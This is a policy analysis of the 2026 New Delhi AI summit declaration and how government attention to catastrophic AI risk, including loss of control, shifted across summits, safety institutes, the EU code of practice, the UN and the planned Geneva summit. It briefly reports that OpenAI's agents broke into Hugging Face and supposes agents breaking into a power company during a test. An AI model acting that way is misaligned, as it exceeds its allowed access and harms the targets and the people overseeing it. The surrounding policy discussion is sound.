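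Some phrases in the declaration resemble Kratsios's own. He said that trust requires "policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest", and in a passage about trust the signatories wanted policy frameworks "promoting the public interest". This may be a coincidence, since officials everywhere use such phrases, or his speechwriters may have borrowed from a declaration that was already finished. Either way, Kratsios could sign it without contradicting his speech.

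Brookings concluded that the US government may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. The administration also had a commercial reason to sign. Kratsios was promoting a programme to export American chips, cloud services and models, and a declaration in favour of adopting AI quickly and widely would help American companies sell them.

India was a valuable partner too. That Friday, India and the United States issued their own declaration on AI, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips. Refusing to sign the host's declaration in the same week would have been awkward, so the United States might have accepted a slightly less agreeable text,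 though nobody tested how far it would go.

### Ninety-two endorsers

The declaration's endorsers include the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. So many hostile governments could perhaps agree only on something very bland.

The number of signatories is a poor explanation for the absence of the word "safe" from the New Delhi declaration in 2026. Most of the important signatories had accepted much stronger language before. China, the EU and Britain all signed the Bletchley Declaration, with its warning of catastrophic harm. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution with "safe, secure and trustworthy" in its title, so nearly every government could accept the word then.

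China in particular seems to have had little to do with the wording. Perrigo describes it as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* cites reports from before the summit that Chinese officials meant to observe and learn without dominating. The officials presented AI as a "public good" that could help developing countries, which is close to India's own theme. China could have commented on a draft even with a smaller delegation, but no such comments have come to light.

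The EU had different reservations. According to DGA Group, it endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some of the schemes because they duplicated work at the UN. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) lists the EU's partnership with India, innovation, international cooperation and "strengthening global AI governance" as reasons for endorsing the text, but the text does not mention governance. Its vague wording let the EU and the US both sign, even though Kratsios said his government totally rejected global AI governance.

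India's wish for a long list of signatories therefore mattered mainly because of the United States. Most of the same countries would have signed a text about risk, as they had in Paris, but the United States probably would not have. A declaration on AI is worth much less to its host if the country with the leading AI companies refuses to sign for a second time.

India worked hard on the list of signatories. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that people expected the text on Friday but it came out late on Saturday. By then the list had passed 70 names, the minimum Vaishnaw had expected, but the text hadn't changed.

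The revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is dated 10 February and already has the final passage on security, word for word. "Safety" had therefore been removed at least six days before the summit opened, which rules out several accounts of a fight at the summit.

The draft from before 10 February does not appear to be public, so it is not known who asked for the changes. DGA Group attributes some of them to "external pressure" but names no government. The US government is the most likely source of the changes because the other major signatories had no known objection to the missing words. This inference is by elimination, and the earlier draft could disprove it. If that draft already lacked "safety" and "inclusivity", India had given them up in advance, perhaps without being asked.

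### What else the summit produced

Besides the declaration, the New Delhi summit produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, signed by thirteen AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI. According to Singh and colleagues, the developers promised to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their systems, so that governments could see the effects on jobs and productivity, and to improve how they test their models in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

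Perrigo notes that these commitments do not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. In Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in extreme cases, not to release a model that crossed them. The New Delhi commitments set no thresholds and never require a company to withhold a model.

The promise on languages could still reduce some risks. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language its developer has barely tested. DGA Group describes the promise as extending safety testing to other languages, but Singh and colleagues describe it as making models more reliable and accessible. A company could keep the promise by checking that its chatbot gives correct crop advice in Tamil, without checking whether it also gives bomb-making advice.

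The Trusted AI Commons is the output that deals most directly with testing. Singh and colleagues describe the original proposal as a shared collection of resources for testing, evaluating and deploying AI in developing countries. This would be useful because few of those countries have an institute that can examine an advanced model. DGA Group reported just after the summit that the Commons had yet to launch publicly. Its value for catastrophic risks would depend on whether it included tests for dangerous capabilities, and the declaration doesn't require such tests.

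The guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI address a more immediate problem, the energy and water that AI systems use. They support ways of measuring both, which India has good reason to want. Singh and colleagues cite estimates that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025, and most of the centres are in cities already short of water. Data centres in India don't have to undergo a full environmental assessment. Voluntary principles look rather weak beside the more than $200 billion of AI investment that companies announced at the summit.

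People at the New Delhi summit did discuss catastrophic risks. Brookings reports that Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, which covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities. DGA Group says that side events often dealt with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that political and business leaders rarely raised these subjects in the main public sessions.

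Perrigo reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did tell the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that he warned of a global totalitarian regime. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence was possible within five years. The signatories, however, wrote only that AI marks "an inflection point" in technology and that today's choices will shape the world of future generations.

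### Was the declaration empty?

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it appeared in the official outcome. He was criticising the companies' commitments as well as the governments.

Other critics cared more about ordinary harms. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) notes that the declaration offers no concrete way to deal with bias, surveillance or job losses, and criticises the signatories for ignoring the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations". India's large technology workforce may be especially exposed to AI that writes software. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*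 argues that the summits never put "societal impact" at the centre of their agendas and had by then pushed it aside.

DFRLab adds in India's defence that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards. It also calls India's emphasis on health, farming and education a "useful corrective" to a narrow debate about existential risk and corporate competition. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked the summit's motto of welfare and happiness for all and told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have used it. *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means*, published in Tech Policy Press, welcomes the aim of spreading AI resources but notes that the declaration is not binding.

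Singh and colleagues argue at greatest length that getting AI to people who lack it is a legitimate way to organise international cooperation and shouldn't have to wait until governments have dealt with safety. One of their examples is Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms, which African countries with similar legal traditions are now trying out because it needs only modest resources. The Global AI Impact Commons, an international collection of such examples, could save a justice ministry from paying for a system that has already failed elsewhere, although Singh and colleagues admit that it would have to start including failures. Carnegie India helped prepare the Commons, so they are not neutral judges of it.

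Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that almost all development of the most advanced systems happens in the United States, with a little in China, so the rest of the world has little need to "weigh in". If he is right, a warning from 90 countries would have achieved little. But his argument is better at explaining which countries have power over AI than at showing what governments should say. Countries that cannot build a dangerous model can still be harmed by one, and the United States and China, which can build them, both signed the declaration.

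Research on Africa partly tests the claim that access is the pressing problem for most signatories. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, and thirteen national AI strategies. They rated the emphasis on development as high in all thirteen. Attention to safety varied widely and mostly concerned disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They found little about the risks of increasingly capable AI systems.

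Six of the thirteen countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration: Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda and Senegal. Iluobe and Selvan rated four of the six countries' strategies, all but Egypt's and Senegal's, as high or medium-high on safety. The defenders are probably right that loss of control was not a priority for these governments. But several had written about disinformation and job losses at home, so their priorities don't explain why the declaration mentions neither.

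Six countries are a small sample, and the ratings depend on how two researchers read documents in which governments often promise more than they deliver. Ethiopia's strategy, for instance, scored medium-high on safety, while its speeches scored low.

Iluobe and Selvan also consider whether safety is a luxury that poor countries can put off until they have met more basic needs. They accept part of this argument, but object that disinformation and surveillance are already doing damage, and that technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent. Delay also creates a practical problem, because a government that adopts foreign AI systems before it can test them has to rely on the developer's word that they are safe. Singh and colleagues suggest an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models independently for countries that cannot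 afford to do it themselves.

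## Whether concern about catastrophe fell or moved to other forums

Governments may have stopped naming catastrophic risks at the summits because they worried less about them, or because they raised them in other forums instead. We cannot tell which from the summit texts alone, because they would look the same in either case.

If governments had become less concerned about catastrophe, they would probably also have cut back their testing of dangerous capabilities, left joint scientific work and kept weapons, cyberattack and loss of control out of new rules. If they had moved their concern to other forums, they would probably have kept naming these risks there, and some of the work in those forums would have started or grown after Seoul.

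The best evidence on whether concern fell or moved to other forums comes from before the New Delhi summit in February 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, so a government that warned about loss of control in September may have been worried all along or may only have been reacting to the break-in.

There was no obvious place for the worry to go. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues wrote that no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable AI systems. They wanted the summits to keep that role, so they had some reason to stress the gap, but the alternatives were certainly scattered:

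| Forum | Catastrophic dangers in its texts or work | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Nobody |
| British AI Security Institute | The same | Nobody |
| American Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack | Nobody |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | The same as the Safety Report, plus nuclear and radiological weapons | Companies may decline to sign, but the law behind it is binding |
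| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None in the founding resolution | Nobody |
| UN Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Speakers named biological weapons and loss of control | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | None in either government's announcement | Nobody |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None in its reported terms | Nobody |

### The International AI Safety Report

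Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio's team kept covering the risks named there after later summits dropped them. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each about two weeks before a summit. Both cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The second edition is narrower than the first, which came out in 2025 and also had sections on market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. In 2026 the scientists concentrated on new risks from the most capable systems, even though diplomats were paying less attention to those risks.

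The 2026 edition also reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. But it judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, although they were improving at some of them.

Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. About as many countries backed the second, including Britain and China. Bengio confirmed to Time that the United States, which had supported the report the year before, declined to back the second edition.

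The long list of backers is weak evidence of what any of those governments believed, because nominating an adviser takes little effort and the governments did not approve the text line by line. The American withdrawal is more informative because somebody had to decide on it, but it is equally consistent with a fall in concern in Washington and with the administration's dislike of international bodies.

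### The safety institutes change their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after it refused to sign the Paris statement. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

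The institute kept working on the risk of AI escaping human control, even though "Security" in its new name sounds like a retreat from that worry. It went on testing whether models could copy themselves, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research. The work it dropped was mostly on the ordinary harms that critics of Bletchley had wanted governments to take more seriously.

The United States went further in June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to study "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

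Lutnick's examples did not include loss of control. He cannot have meant "demonstrable" to cover only harms that had already happened, which would exclude most catastrophes, because his examples included chemical weapons and nobody had used a chatbot to kill people with a nerve agent. A month later the administration's AI Action Plan proposed research on controlling AI systems, which suggests that officials had not dismissed loss of control entirely.

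The centre's work is also hard to separate from commercial rivalry. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek weaker and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but an office with orders to promote American AI has a motive to look harder for faults in Chinese models, so its testing is not purely a sign of concern about danger.

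The institutes also work together through a network that grew out of the statement leaders endorsed in Seoul. Velasco and colleagues list its members as institutes from nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) and the European AI Office. In 2025 the members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered cyberattack and fraud. That December they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

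The network's new name accurately describes a group that measures things, since its members have never decided which results would be unacceptable. China is not a member, and Velasco and colleagues warned that summits that relied heavily on the network could make China feel excluded.

### The European Union's list of systemic risks

The EU wrote the most exact official account of catastrophic risk since Seoul five months after the Paris summit. This was the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models who sign the chapter on safety and security agree to assess four risks every time:

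- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including cases where a model makes it much easier for an attacker to begin.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, for instance on a power grid.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

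This list includes cyberattack, the most puzzling omission from the Seoul statement. It also includes nuclear weapons among the dangers, and its definition of manipulation covers some of what the Bletchley signatories had called disinformation.

The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But the AI Act is law, so a company that rejects the code must show in another way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and under its original timetable that power began in August 2026. No other forum in the table can impose similar penalties.

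The EU's member states therefore had a law that covered catastrophic risk when they endorsed summit texts that left such risk out. This is strong evidence that European concern survived. It is weaker evidence that the concern moved from the summits to the law, because member states gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day leaders met in Seoul, when the summits still dealt with severe risks. Independent experts drafted the Act's code of practice, so its wording is a poor guide to what each government feared. France, for example, had tried to weaken the Act's rules on powerful models.

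### The United Nations

The UN seemed a suitable forum for discussing catastrophic risks from AI because nearly every country belongs to it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Like the summits, both deal only with civil uses of AI. Governments asked the panel to summarise research without recommending policies, and planned for the Dialogue to end with a summary by its chairs rather than a negotiated text. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments.

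The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for AI, spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of some 40 governments. The threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, which are closer to the concerns of the Paris summit than to those of Bletchley.

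Up to the New Delhi summit, Britain and the EU kept working on all the dangers the summits had dropped, and the United States kept working on most of them. Hardly any of this work began in response to the summits dropping those dangers, since governments had already set up the institutes and passed the AI Act. For the many signatories with neither a testing institute nor a similar law, there is little sign that concern moved to other forums, and in some cases it may never have been strong.

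### After the summer of 2026

By September 2026, governments were talking about the control of AI much more openly. Twenty-two heads of state and government urged stricter international oversight of the most capable systems, though critics warned that their plan was a sham solution (Reich, 2026, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*).

On 23 September France convened the UN Security Council to hear from Bengio and the heads of three AI companies. A European diplomat said the meeting's main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI "losing control", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The diplomat worried most that algorithms reacting to one another could start a war. This differs a little from the danger ministers had described in Seoul, because two military systems could escalate a crisis while each did what its owner had told it to do.

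The clearest warnings came from people who did not represent governments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of biological weapons and loss of control over advanced models. He asked for common testing standards, international reporting of serious incidents and agreements against using AI to make such weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, called the dangers "real and imminent" in Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also called for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

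Clément Delangue of Hugging Face drew a different lesson from the attack on his company. According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), he said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model in its response because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards meant to keep models from helping attackers had apparently hindered a defender, which complicates the case for making those safeguards stricter.

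The governments disagreed much as they had before. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the French foreign minister wanted an international framework for regulating AI, and his British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that companies could not be left to protect the public. China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and ways to respond to emergencies. Michael Kratsios, who had led the American delegation in New Delhi, again opposed a global regulator. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

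The Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, but this meeting was only a briefing. The Council had held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, before Bletchley, so its interest in the subject didn't come from the summits. France's part in the meeting is more surprising, since the chief organiser of its own summit had dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction. The incidents may have changed minds in France, or a foreign minister chairing a meeting on security may have different priorities from officials trying to attract investment.

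Within three days, the United States and China had each announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither announcement names a danger or defines an incident.

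The missing definition matters. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, officials in Washington would need to know whether to call Beijing, how soon, and how to show that nobody had ordered the attack. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said it was unclear how either government would give that assurance. If the agents only stole a password, or if a Chinese company copied an American model, it is unclear whether the channel would apply.

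The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The promise is hard to rely on because it was spoken and only one side has described it, and it concerns military AI, which the summits leave out.

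At home, the Trump administration turned to the companies. On 29 September six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but has little to check if those rules don't say how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

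These reactions show that concern about control was higher in September 2026 than the New Delhi declaration suggested. They do little to explain why the declaration, issued seven months earlier, did not mention it.

### The summit in Geneva

In June 2025 Switzerland decided to seek the next summit, mainly for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The ministries for communications and foreign affairs gave these reasons in a paper to the rest of the government, later released with other documents as UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026). They wanted to show off Swiss research, encourage Swiss firms to use AI and defend Geneva's position while UN headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York. The harms they mentioned were inequality, discrimination, opaque decisions and the misuse of personal data.

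They also proposed inviting ministers instead of presidents and prime ministers, because security for heads of government would cost several million francs more. Their budget was about 5 million francs, against about 43 million for Bletchley. Ministers attract less attention, but the ministers at Seoul endorsed the series' strongest language on risk.

*Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, sets out the official plan for the June 2027 summit. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, will help to shape the summit. It has two priorities: using AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The New Delhi declaration did not use the word "safe". The Geneva plan does, but the word could refer to anything from a nerve agent to a faulty hospital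 chatbot.

Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes a workshop in May where civil society groups wanted the summit to give priority to existing harms, such as biometric surveillance and the use of people's data without their consent, as well as long-term frontier risks. They also asked for a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timetable for each. Such a register would help with both kinds of risk, since the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds had no named owner.

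The incidents do not seem to have changed the official agenda. The communications office published the two priorities on 14 August, about a month after the attack on Hugging Face, and did not mention extreme risks, though it said the framework could accommodate new developments. In September, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, Rösti still favoured minimal regulation, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). His main aim for the summit, as in July, was to make Switzerland more attractive to AI companies, followed by progress in international cooperation.

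Rösti told the newspaper Blick that he did not want to "strangle" innovation. He saw the companies' slowdown as a good sign, because serious damage would also ruin their reputations. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) adds that he wants a joint declaration in Geneva that governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates. But fear for its reputation restrains a company only if it expects the damage and people can trace that damage back to it.

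In early October, members of all six groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, demanded that the government put extreme risks at the centre of the summit. They wanted verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*.

Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that in November the government opposed a motion to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty about severe AI risks, although it shared part of the concern. But it was willing to accept the cross-party motions, which would instruct it to seek internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, based on what the models can do, and to support a network for independent testing and verification. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt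 Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* notes that the government gave no reasons for accepting them.

Minimum standards based on capabilities would be quite close to the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul. But the motions still needed a vote in the National Council, and a motion binds the Swiss government only when both chambers accept it. Even then, Switzerland would have to persuade everyone else. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who helped to write the motions, said in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government had "developed an appetite" after some hesitation and now spoke more ambitiously about Geneva. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's support for his motion backs up his claim. By late November the published priorities had not changed since August, but the host's own goals had probably begun to shift.

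### A separate track for the most capable systems

The Geneva summit will face the problem that weakened the last two texts, which is how to discuss extreme risks when many of the governments attending have other priorities. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed solving this by dividing the series into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI and produce any political declaration, while Track 2 would cover AI's public benefits and be open to many more countries.

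Members of Track 1 would qualify by criteria such as their AI capabilities, their expertise, their regulations and whether leading developers fall under their jurisdiction. The proposal suggests fifteen countries and the EU:

- In Europe: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.
- In Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.
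- In North America: Canada and the United States.

Leading AI companies would also attend, perhaps as observers. The members of Track 1 would set its agenda and choose the hosts of future summits.

The obvious objection is that this excludes most of the world. No African or Latin American country is on the list, not even Kenya, which belongs to the network of safety institutes. A new disease designed with the help of AI would spread beyond the fifteen countries, and countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most. The discussion would include companies but not the governments of most potential victims.

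Velasco and colleagues accept that choosing members could look biased, and suggest reviewing the criteria periodically and considering geographical diversity. Their main defence is that smaller groups reach agreements more easily, and that poorer countries already have a voice on broader questions at the UN and elsewhere. That is true, but the UN's panel and Dialogue were not set up to decide how much risk from frontier models is acceptable, so a voice there is a poor substitute for one in Track 1.

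Small groups do not always do better. At Seoul, the leaders' text was vaguer on risk than the one their ministers endorsed with a much larger group. A small group would still not resolve the hardest disagreement, because the United States and China would both be in it.

A good compromise would be to let a small group draft the text on extreme risks and then let any country sign it. This would achieve most of the speed that Velasco and colleagues want, and countries that have not built a frontier model, such as Kenya, could still object to one.
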